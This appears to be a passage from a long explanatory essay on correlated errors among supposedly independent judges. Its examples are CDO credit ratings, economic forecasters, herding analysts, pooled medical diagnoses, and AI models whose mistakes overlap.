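The AAA securities defaulted about 12 times as often as S&P had assumed, but still only one in a thousand defaulted. CDOs did far worse because they held many of the BBB tranches. More than 80 per cent of the mortgage-type CDOs issued in 2007 suffered an "event of default", which typically meant the pool was no longer worth enough to cover the tranches originally rated AAA.

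If all the BBB securities had formed one large uniform pool, the formula would have put the probability of 56 per cent of them defaulting at about 1 in 3 million with a correlation of 0.3, and about 1 in 700 with a correlation of 0.8. Using a correlation of 0.8 would not have predicted the crash, but it would have made a AAA rating hard to justify for a CDO made of such securities.

Fees are another possible explanation. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could choose the agency that offered the most favourable one. Agency emails released by a US Senate committee in 2010 show pressure to keep market share and some internal doubts about ratings. But MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger of these CDOs and ignored it to earn fees. Most of the agency staff he interviewed were CDO specialists, who had reason to present their errors as honest.

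Better evidence comes from a similar product, CDOs that contained tranches of other CDOs based on corporate debt. A single group rated both levels and analysed the underlying debts directly, which made these products less profitable to create. The agencies earned fees on both products, so fees alone cannot easily explain why they checked this one more thoroughly than the other.

### Economists with the same data

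Economists who forecast growth may use different models but the same government statistics. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared quarterly forecasts of US national output from 1971 to 1982 by three commercial firms and the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. The forecasts covered output with and without adjustment for inflation, one to four quarters ahead. All 48 correlations between pairs of forecasters' errors were between 0.82 and 0.96.

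At correlations that high, four forecasters have an effective number of opinions between 1.0 and 1.2. In Clemen and Winkler's figures, averaging the four forecasts reduced mean squared error by only 4 to 11 per cent, depending on the quantity and how far ahead the forecast was. If the forecasters had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, the reduction would have been 75 per cent. Their average errors were close to zero, so constant bias cannot explain the small gain.

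More elaborate ways of combining the forecasts did not help. Clemen and Winkler weighted the forecasts using correlations estimated from past errors. The correlations were so high that tiny changes in the estimates produced extreme weights. In one case the four forecasts ranged from 3.3 to 8.5 per cent growth and actual growth was 6.8 per cent, but the weighted combination predicted a fall of 9 per cent. A simple average had a mean squared error 17.6 per cent lower than the weighted combination's. Wilson found that allowing for correlation improved the forecasts of expert panels, so the benefit evidently depends on how well researchers can estimate the correlation.

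Four organisations in one turbulent decade are a narrow sample, but later surveys show a similar pattern. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters collects individual economists' forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), which used data accessed in October 2025, describes the correlation between their errors as significant. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averaging more of the survey's forecasts improves accuracy, but the gains shrink rapidly. In a similar survey by the European Central Bank, forecasters tend to overstate or understate growth together. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) attributes this to their use of the same public information.

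Some of this shared error is unavoidable. If a war disrupts oil supplies a month after everyone has published a forecast, all the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, separated avoidable errors from surprises by using machine learning to find what forecasters could have learned from public information. Even professional forecasters gave too much weight to their own judgment compared with that information, and their forecasts of growth and inflation swung widely between optimism and pessimism.

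A consensus of such forecasters can give little warning of a recession. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a period with 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell. It compared the average of private forecasts with forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table gives the number of these recessions for which each source forecast a fall in output.

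| Date of forecast | Private average | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 |

Private forecasters and the IMF missed recessions about equally often and by similar amounts, so a government that checked one against the other would have gained almost nothing. Growth forecasts from both sources, made in April of the year before a recession, were too high by an average of 5.85 percentage points.

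The count of five correctly predicted recessions is limited evidence of bad judgment. Economies were in recession only 12 per cent of the time, so a forecaster without a specific warning should expect growth. The private forecast is also an average, which could hide individual economists who foresaw a recession. In April of the year before, that average wrongly predicted a recession in only 8 of the 1,153 cases in which none occurred.

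An and colleagues considered whether forecasters fail to predict recessions because they lack information or because they lack the incentive. Wrongly predicting a recession may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than correctly predicting one helps it. But forecasters missed strong booms in much the same way, which suggests that their models have trouble with any large departure from normal growth. An and colleagues think this gives some support, though not conclusive support, to the information explanation.

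### When agreeing is safer

Professionals may also have a reason to publish an opinion they do not hold. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that a manager who cares about his reputation may copy another manager and ignore his own information. The key assumption, according to Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, is that able managers "observe a piece of the same truth" while the others see unrelated noise.

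The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the argument works:

1. Half of all managers are able and half are not, and nobody knows which are which, including the managers themselves.
2. Each manager privately receives a good or bad signal about a project that has an even chance of success. All able managers receive the same signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A manager who is not able receives a random one.
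3. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second then gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the second still gives the project an even chance.
4. Employers see both choices and the result. If they assume that each manager followed his own signal, they can calculate the probability that the second manager is able.

| Second manager's choice | If the project succeeds | If the project fails |
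|---|---|---|
| Invests as well | 65% | 46% |
| Declines | 13% | 53% |

If he invests, employers will on average put the chance that he is able at about 56 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if he declines. Copying protects his reputation even if further information convinces him that the project has only a 20 per cent chance of success, because he can then expect a rating of about 50 per cent if he copies and 45 per cent if he declines.

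In this example, the second manager benefits from copying the first because failing together looks less bad than failing alone. When able managers are wrong, they all make the same mistake, so a shared failure is consistent with ability, whereas a lone failure suggests that the manager saw only noise. If able managers' errors were unrelated, the second manager would gain nothing by copying.

Once employers expect a manager to copy others, they learn nothing from his choice about his ability or the project. If ten managers copied the first, all their decisions would reflect only one opinion. Scharfstein and Stein conclude that copying can be rational for the managers but wasteful for society, because it discards the managers' own information.

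Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate earnings forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In the paper's 1998 version, older analysts departed further from the consensus than younger ones and tended to publish earlier. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, similarly found that bold forecasts were more common among experienced analysts, those with a record of accuracy and those at large firms.

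This pattern fits the reputational theory, since newcomers have the least established reputations. But it could have other causes, such as experienced analysts having more information that others lack, and so better grounds for disagreeing.

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to make better career moves. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. These incentives create a shared bias if most analysts respond by raising their forecasts.

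Some forecasters instead have an incentive to differ from their peers. Laster and colleagues in 1999 and Lamont in 2002 found that some economists publish forecasts more extreme than their true expectations. If fifty economists correctly predict 2 per cent growth, none of them stands out, but an economist who alone correctly predicts a recession may become famous.

When forecasters exaggerate their differences, their forecasts look more independent than the knowledge behind them. Two economists who both expect 2 per cent growth might publish 1 and 3 per cent, and averaging those forecasts only returns the 2 per cent they both expected. An observer therefore cannot use the spread of published forecasts to judge how much independent information a group has.

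### Why separate opinions gave little protection in 2008

In January 2008 private forecasters expected, on average, that the US economy would grow by about 3 per cent in 2009, but it shrank by about 3 per cent. Investors had relied on credit ratings that treated a nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely. Although ratings and growth forecasts came from different professions, users of one got no early warning from the other.

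The mortgage market once had a more independent check. Investors in BBB tranches stood to lose money soon after the lowest tranche failed, so many of them studied the individual loans, sometimes with their own models of default. As late as 2001–3, sellers might give them a week for this, and they could refuse to buy unless the seller replaced the worst loans. By 2005–6, CDOs were buying about 90 per cent of newly issued subprime BBB tranches, and the time for analysis had often shrunk to less than a day. One interviewee told MacKenzie that CDO creators complained about the quality of the loans but still had to buy something to earn their fees.

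People who distrusted the mortgages could still trust the ratings. In 2006 a group of traders at Morgan Stanley bet $2 billion that BBB mortgage tranches would fail. To cover the cost of maintaining the bet, they insured at least $16 billion of top-rated CDO tranches against default. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranche that the traders expected to fail. The traders lost $9 billion even though they were right about the mortgages.

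Other banks had made the same judgment. Merrill Lynch declined to buy such insurance from Morgan Stanley because of a price difference of about $800,000 a year on $2 billion of CDOs, which it would surely have paid if it had seen a real risk. UBS and Mizuho took over parts of Morgan Stanley's position in July 2007, apparently on terms close to full value. The banks may all have been relying on the same AAA rating, even though their willingness to trade with one another could have looked like independent confirmation that the CDOs were safe.

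A few investors reached a different conclusion. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mainly by betting against subprime mortgages. At first such bets allowed the market to grow, because banks could build new CDOs that took the other side of them. Sceptics' opinions became easier to see after January 2006, when dealers launched a public index of the cost of insuring subprime securities. The index showed a sharp loss of confidence early in 2007, but by then the banks held many of the CDOs.

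### Analysts who use AI

Generative AI could make analysts' forecasts more alike if many of them asked the same system to summarize the same documents. It could also make them less alike by giving each analyst more time to look for information that others lack.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied what happened after FactSet, a financial data company, added generative AI to its platform. Analysts who used it drew on a wider range of information and published more of their reports within three days of an earnings announcement. But accuracy fell among analysts who covered complex groups of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. This decline was weak or absent among those with lighter workloads. Before the change, FactSet's users worked mainly at smaller firms and had less experience, so the results may not apply to the whole profession.

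These results concern accuracy, and analysts can become less accurate without making the same errors. Other research linked brokers' own investments in AI to bolder and better earnings forecasts, particularly where analysts could obtain private information. According to that research, analysts used the time they saved to seek out such information, for example by joining more calls with company managers. This is evidence against convergence, but bolder forecasts can still share an error if analysts rely on the same system for part of their work.

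*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) considers the related danger that generative AI leads private investors to trade in the same direction. Private investors have different incentives from analysts, who risk their jobs when they depart from the consensus. To find out whether AI has made analysts' errors more alike, researchers would need to check whether the correlation between pairs of analysts' errors rose after both adopted the same tool, and whether it rose more than it did for pairs who used different tools or none.

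## What pooling independent diagnoses gains, and where it fails

When Clemen and Winkler averaged economic forecasts, accuracy improved little because the forecasters shared most of their errors. Researchers can test doctors the same way. If nine doctors always made the same mistakes, pooling their diagnoses would gain nothing, and if their errors were unrelated, the pooled diagnosis would almost always be right. Results usually fall between these extremes.

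### How researchers combine diagnoses

The experiments follow a similar plan. Researchers collect cases with known answers, and many doctors diagnose each case without consulting anyone. A computer then draws random groups from the doctors who saw a case, combines the members' answers by a fixed rule and compares the result with the correct answer. The members of a group never meet, and one doctor can belong to thousands of groups.

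Researchers usually pool answers to a yes-or-no question by vote. When doctors can write any diagnosis, researchers may pick the most common one (the plurality) or merge the doctors' ranked lists. A common way to merge lists is the 1/r rule, which gives a diagnosis 1/r points for being in place r on a doctor's list, so first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3.

Suppose three doctors see the woman with the torn aorta. The first lists a heart attack and then a torn aorta, the second lists only a torn aorta, and the third lists a strained muscle and then a torn aorta. The torn aorta gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2 points, and the other two diagnoses get 1 each. The torn aorta comes first on the merged list even though two of the three doctors ranked something else first. If all three had listed only a heart attack, the merged list would also have contained only a heart attack,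 and it would have been wrong.

### The size of the gain

The largest study of this kind, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases from their own practice for others to solve. Each case had ten answers. A person or group counted as right if a correct diagnosis was among the top three on their list. Individuals were right 62.5 per cent of the time, pairs 75.1 per cent (according to the Harvard Gazette) and groups of nine 85.6 per cent.

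Groups also beat individual specialists. In 166 cases, someone from the relevant speciality, such as a cardiologist for a heart case, had given an answer. These specialists were right 66.3 per cent of the time, while pairs of people from other fields were right 77.7 per cent of the time. But the specialists were a weak comparison, because people from other fields working alone got 63.9 per cent of the same cases right.

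Part of the gain could come from the merged list having room for three diagnoses, when an individual may have offered only one. Barnett and colleagues therefore tried the strictest scoring, which took one diagnosis from each person and counted only the group's top choice. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) noted in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* that Barnett's team had merged different wordings of the correct diagnosis but not of wrong ones, so correct answers collected points more easily. Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed the same cases, using software to match each answer to a standard dictionary of medical terms, so that "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" counted as one diagnosis. The software could match the correct answer in 1,333 cases. Pooling still helped, which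 suggests that the unequal treatment of synonyms had not created the gain. Some of the improvement may have come from larger groups being more likely to include someone whose wording the software recognised. Because the study reused the same cases, it checks the earlier method but adds no new evidence about doctors.

Mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, require a simpler decision about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 101 American radiologists' readings of 182 mammograms in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2 per cent of the women with cancer and 33.6 per cent of those without it. They then varied the quorum, the share of a group that must favour a recall. Compared with a single radiologist, groups of five found more cancers at about the same rate of false recalls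 under one quorum, and about as many cancers with false recalls cut to 22.6 per cent under another.

*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) reports that groups of eight non-experts sorted images of skin lesions into seven categories about as accurately as single experts, who were right 68.4 per cent of the time.

| Study | What the figure measures | One person | Smaller group | Larger group |
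|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among the top three | 62.5% | 75.1% (two) | 85.6% (nine) |
| Kurvers and colleagues (2023) | The same, by exact match | 46% | – | 76% (ten) |
| Wolf and colleagues | Cancers found, at a similar rate of false recalls | 76.2% | – | 86.1% (five) |
| Rinner and colleagues | Skin lesions sorted correctly by non-experts | 58.6% | 64.9% (four) | 68.5% (eight) |

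The first extra opinion helps most. In Barnett's figures, a second person raised accuracy by 12.6 points, the next three by about 1.7 points each, and the four after that by about 1.3 points each. Wolf and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Gains would shrink as groups grew even if errors were independent, so the flattening alone does not prove that doctors share errors. Wolf's figures can be compared with the results expected from radiologists whose errors are unrelated. The comparison assumes that each radiologist has the average rates of 76.2 and 33.6 per cent, that every cancer is equally hard to see, that every healthy scan is equally misleading, and that the group decides by majority.

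| Independent readers | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 90.9% | 21.4% |
| 9 | 96.0% | 14.9% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 9.2% |

Five real radiologists found 86.1 per cent of cancers and recalled about a third of healthy women. Three radiologists whose errors were independent would have found almost as many cancers with fewer false recalls, so the five were equivalent to slightly fewer than three independent readers. Increasing an independent group from nine to fifteen would have cut the share of cancers missed from 4.0 to 1.3 per cent, but the real groups barely improved beyond nine.

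Barnett's largest group gives a rougher estimate. If people's misses were independent and a group's merged list always kept a correct diagnosis that any member gave, two people would both miss in 0.375² = 14.1 per cent of cases, and nine would all miss in only about 1 case in 7,000. The real groups of nine got 14.4 per cent of cases wrong, so on these assumptions their nine opinions were worth about two independent ones. The estimate is probably low, because the 1/r rule sometimes drops a correct diagnosis that only one or two members gave, and shared error doesn't cause that loss.

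A pair's merged list can be right only if at least one of the two people was right, so the figure for pairs implies that both missed the diagnosis in at most 24.9 per cent of cases. The second person therefore caught at least a third of the first one's misses. If their errors had been independent, the second person would have caught 62.5 per cent.

The shortfall is larger for the skin images. If eight independent people were each right 58.6 per cent of the time and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other six categories, their most common answer would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The real groups reached 68.5 per cent, probably because some lesions are hard for everyone and tend to resemble one wrong category.

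### When the best doctor beats the group

A group that beats its average member can still do worse than its best one. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) studied when a group beats its best member, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. Groups did so only when their members were about equally accurate.

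A majority vote can be less accurate than the best doctor in the group even when the doctors' errors are independent. If three doctors are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time. The first doctor does better alone because the other two outvote her more often when she is right than when she is wrong. If the three are right 80, 75 and 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84.5 per cent of the time, which is better than any of them alone.

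Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern when chiropractors and radiologists checked lower-back X-rays for serious abnormalities, in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*. They scored each reader with Youden's index, which adds the share of abnormal scans the reader catches to the share of normal scans the reader clears, and subtracts 1. A perfect reader scores 1 and a guesser scores 0. Three readers voting together scored higher than the best of the three when their individual scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average, and lower when the gap was wider. For example, two readers who both clear 90 per cent of normal scans, but catch 80 and 60 per cent of the abnormal ones, differ by 0.2.

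A hospital can use this result only if it keeps records of how accurate each doctor is. Without such records, Kurvers and colleagues advise combining opinions, since the group at least beats its average member. Seniority is a poor substitute for the records. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues found in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024) that choosing the most experienced general practitioner's diagnosis gave worse results than the average practitioner. Choosing the most confident practitioner's diagnosis helped only slightly.

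### Cases that most doctors get wrong

Blanchard and colleagues also reported results case by case, using answers from two earlier experiments in Britain. In one, 260 general practitioners diagnosed nine fictitious patients online. In the other, 30 practitioners questioned actors playing patients in a mock consulting room. Blanchard and colleagues formed groups of three to nine practitioners and took each group's most common diagnosis.

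Pooling diagnoses raised average accuracy in both experiments but lowered it in some cases. Groups did better than individuals on eight of the nine online patients. When practitioners saw actors without computer assistance, groups did worse on five of the twelve cases. Pooling generally gave worse results as cases became harder, and practitioners working alone were right 48 per cent of the time with the actors, compared with 63 per cent online.

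Whether pooling helps or harms on a hard case also depends on whether the doctors who get it wrong make the same mistake. On a yes-or-no question they always do, so voting does harm whenever most doctors are wrong. With many possible diagnoses, a group can be right on a case that only 40 per cent of doctors get right, as long as the other 60 per cent disagree with one another. If those 60 per cent all make the same mistake, the group will usually be wrong.

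In *Unity Is Intelligence*, Ronzio, Campagner and colleagues (2021) asked students, recent graduates and residents to read ten electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. They collected 75 to 140 readings of each tracing, then simulated votes by groups of up to 30 readers. On two of the tracings, only about 10 per cent of readers were correct, and larger groups did worse because adding votes made the popular wrong answer more likely to win.

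Cardiology residents read one of those two tracings correctly. Groups of the other readers became less likely to get it right as they grew, so a patient would have been better off with one resident than with thirty of the others. Ronzio and colleagues suggest that this kind of tracing is easy to recognise after seeing it once, but that most of the readers, who had trained at the same institution, had probably never seen it.

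Pooling can also help with a very hard case. Another tracing had several findings, and only 3.5 per cent of individuals interpreted it fully. Accuracy rose almost steadily with group size, probably because different readers had noticed different parts of the answer.

Taking only a group's most common answer discards what a minority knows, but a longer list can keep it. When Ronzio and colleagues accepted any of a group's five most common answers, accuracy on the tracing that the residents had read correctly was 79 percentage points higher than for individual readers. Someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the five, which may be difficult for a doctor with the same gap in knowledge.

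### Who answered, and who wrote the answers

*Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a 2019 review, found that only six of its fifteen studies measured whether groups reached the right diagnosis. Studies that do measure accuracy often take place under conditions unlike those of a clinic. Nearly 80 per cent of participants in Barnett's study were students, residents or fellows, and *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) pooled the decisions of medical students. Barnett and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between residents or fellows and fully qualified doctors. But equally accurate groups can differ in how much their errors overlap, and people who have recently learned from the same textbooks may share more errors than doctors who have spent decades in different clinics.

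An expert panel reviewed the cases submitted to the Human Diagnosis Project, and the organisers could remove any that many users had flagged as unclear or of poor quality. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 study that this selection may have excluded very difficult or rare cases. Users may be especially likely to flag a case when almost all of them disagree with its official answer, and those are the cases that would reveal a shared error. Each case's author also chose which symptoms and test results to include, already knowing the diagnosis. Doctors in a clinic have to find the relevant facts themselves, and they can all overlook the same one.

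A more serious problem is that members of the profession wrote many of the answers counted as correct. Suppose American fire investigators had tested themselves in 1985 on photographs of crazed windows, using a respected colleague's opinions as the answers. Most would have said arson, as would the colleague, so they would have scored well, and pooling would have raised their scores further. An answer key that contains a profession's shared mistakes overstates both its members' accuracy and the benefit of pooling.

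How much this matters depends on where the reference diagnoses came from. Wolf and colleagues knew whether each woman had cancer, and a laboratory had examined tissue from every skin lesion labelled malignant. These diagnoses rest on evidence the readers did not have, although pathologists can make shared errors too. For some of the harmless moles in Rinner's study, however, the reference diagnosis was only an expert consensus.

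For the magnetic resonance scans in the lower-back study, two experienced radiologists set the reference answers, and a third decided when they disagreed. They disagreed on only six images, and Kurvers and colleagues obtained similar results without those six. Excluding these images addresses the doubtful cases, but it cannot reveal an abnormality that all three radiologists would have missed or misread, because there would have been no disagreement.

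Ronzio and colleagues suggest re-examining the answer to any case where most readers favour a different one. This could expose an author's mistake, but readers who made the same mistake would confirm it. Later evidence, such as findings from surgery or an autopsy, or the patient's response to treatment, would be a better check, but doctors often lack it.

Fictitious patients avoid the problem in one sense, because the writer decides what illness each patient has. Each of Blanchard's cases had only one diagnosis consistent with all the facts. Such cases can test whether doctors apply medical knowledge correctly, but not whether that knowledge is wrong. A test written in 1985 could have included a patient with extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and the model answer might well have been a drug that CAST later found to increase deaths.

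### Double reading in practice

Outside experiments, the closest equivalent to pooling is double reading. In Europe, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram separately and discuss it if they disagree, while in the United States usually only one reads it.

Two readers cannot form a majority when they disagree, so a pair gains less from voting than a group of three. At the average rates in Wolf's study, two independent radiologists would find 94 per cent of cancers but also recall 56 per cent of healthy women if the clinic recalled every woman whom either one flagged. If the clinic recalled only women whom both flagged, the figures would be 58 and 11 per cent. In several studies that Kurvers and colleagues cite in the lower-back paper, second opinions caught more cancers but also led to more false recalls. According to Wolf and colleagues, other studies found fewer false recalls, depending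 on the clinic's recall policy.

Discussion can break a tie better than a coin toss, because one radiologist may point out something the other overlooked. But the more senior or more insistent radiologist may prevail, which is partly why Wolf and colleagues prefer a fixed voting rule. Kurvers and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they did not know how pooling separate opinions compares with a group discussion.

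Results from simulated groups also assume that the second reader does not know the first reader's conclusion. If the first report is already in the file, the second reader is in much the same position as the FBI examiners who checked the Mayfield fingerprint knowing that a colleague had declared a match. The two readers' errors could then overlap far more than those of Wolf's radiologists.

To save specialists' time, Wolf and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read each mammogram separately and asking additional radiologists to vote only when the two disagree. Like Levmore's proposal for appeals, this adds opinions where they can change the result of a vote. It would not help a woman whose cancer the first two radiologists both missed, because nobody would look at her scan again.

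## How alike the errors of AI systems are, compared with those of experts

A hospital that wants more opinions on a difficult case can now ask AI systems instead of more doctors. Researchers have measured how often these systems make the same mistakes as one another, and have done so more thoroughly than for any profession, partly because models can answer thousands of test questions cheaply.

### One model, one company or several companies

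Someone can collect several AI answers by asking one model repeatedly, asking different models from one company, or asking models from different companies. One model can answer the same question differently each time because a large language model normally chooses its words partly at random.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the most accurate model in one test, compared with 0.42 between answers from six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, three answers from that model are worth about 1.2 independent answers, and three from different models about 1.6. If each model is wrong 15 per cent of the time, a second answer from the same model would repeat about 83 per cent of the first answer's errors, and an answer from a different model would repeat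 about 51 per cent. On a very different task, fingerprint examiners repeated 30 per cent of their own wrongful exclusions when they saw the same prints months later.

Choosing models from different companies made much less difference. Hossain and colleagues measured this with AI judges that picked the better of two responses. Their comparison included open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run.

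| Answers compared | Error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.80 | Chen |
| Different models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | Chen |
| Models from one company, on an easier and a harder test | 0.53 and 0.40 | Chen |
| Models from different companies, on the same two tests | 0.46 and 0.38 | Chen |
| Google's Gemini models as judges | 0.40 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Leading models from different companies as judges | 0.42 | Hossain and colleagues |
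| A leading model and an open-weight model as judges | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

The last row suggests that a leading model's best partner is a very different model, but the open-weight judges were also less accurate on that test. Combining models of unequal accuracy can make the results worse, as it can with doctors. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models, and on average a majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on the harder test and 2 on the easier one.

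Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. On one, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs agreed on 42 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 12.7 per cent if they had chosen wrong options at random. On the other, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, and pairs agreed on 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

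Some models made nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using one to check the other would have been almost no help.

Kim and colleagues estimated what made two models more likely to agree when both were wrong. On the four-option leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with estimated agreement rising from 60 per cent for two average models to 74 per cent when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, agreement rose by 7 points for models from the same company, 8 for models with the same base architecture, and about 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

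### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

Accurate models might agree on wrong answers more often simply because they fail only on tricky questions, where one wrong option is especially tempting. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this with a similarity measure that works like kappa but calculates the agreement expected by chance from the two models' accuracy.

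Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 36 per cent of questions and both wrong on 16 per cent. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both got wrong, so they would agree on about 41 per cent of all questions. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as fairly similar.

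Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the rise. But their similarity measure assumes that independent models find every question equally hard, so part of any pair's similarity may come from questions that are hard for every model.

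Hossain and colleagues also allowed for difficulty, using the open-weight judges' errors to estimate how hard each item was. The correlation between leading models stayed almost the same, and they did not identify what causes it. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures. These resemble the shared textbooks and courses of a profession, but nobody has separated their effects.

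The overlap between leading models varies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini, the two that deviated least, correlated at only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the rest.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

An average correlation between pairs does not show how often a whole group fails together. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. No vote or other method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems.

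Chen tried to predict this rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using the Gaussian copula, the formula that rating agencies applied to mortgage debt. It predicted 2.1 per cent, less than half the actual rate. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3 per cent. Chen concludes that all the models fail some problems for a common reason that pairwise correlations cannot capture. However, seventeen problems are a small sample, and a few mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because models that answered those problems correctly would be marked wrong.

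The format of the questions matters too. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When the same questions required a written answer, every model was wrong on 10 of them. If 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question is less than one in a million, so a multiple-choice test can hide a gap that all the models share. Diagnosis is closer to a written answer, because doctors are not given four options to choose from. One weakness of the written test is that a panel of five AI models graded the answers.

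In hiring, a joint failure can mean that every employer rejects the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that filled the same kind of job by interviewing the quarter of applicants their AI model ranked highest. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would be 75 per cent if all the firms used one model, and 0.3 per cent if they ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20 per cent were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of their rejections were errors.

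### Doctors and models on the same cases

Few studies test people and models on the same cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did so in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases and 40,762 doctors' diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, which also supplied Barnett's cases. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

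On average, doctors left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49 per cent of cases, and the models did so in 34 to 54 per cent. When a model missed the diagnosis, a doctor listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, compared with the 51 per cent expected if their errors were independent. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a doctor's misses and a model's, for both the most and the least accurate model. Doctors and models therefore make partly different mistakes, but their errors are far from independent. Groups of five doctors missed 22 per cent of cases, and the models missed most of those too.

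The models agreed with one another on the top diagnosis more often than they agreed with doctors, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. The comparison did not include pairs of doctors, so it does not show whether two doctors are as likely to make the same mistake as two models are. The results for pairs in Barnett's study imply that the correlation between two people's misses was at most about 0.46, so two doctors' errors may overlap more or less than a doctor's and a model's do.

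Mixed groups of doctors and models were the most accurate. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Those two models were also more accurate than the average doctor, so this alone does not show that their errors were usefully different. The weakest model was less accurate than the average doctor but still generally improved the groups it joined, which is better evidence of a useful difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the errors of newer ones may overlap with doctors' errors to a different degree.

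*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) compared only one pair of experts, two dermatologists, with image-recognition models that judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant. It measured how often the members of each group were all right or all wrong about the same lesion, compared with a baseline. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the models were all right or all wrong together more often than the baseline for darker skin and slightly less often for lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference. The contrast was stronger when the researchers included a third model.

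Two dermatologists are too few to represent the profession, and the models date from 2017 to 2020. Still, the contrast shows that the overlap between models' errors can depend on the patient, so an average over all patients may understate it for some groups.

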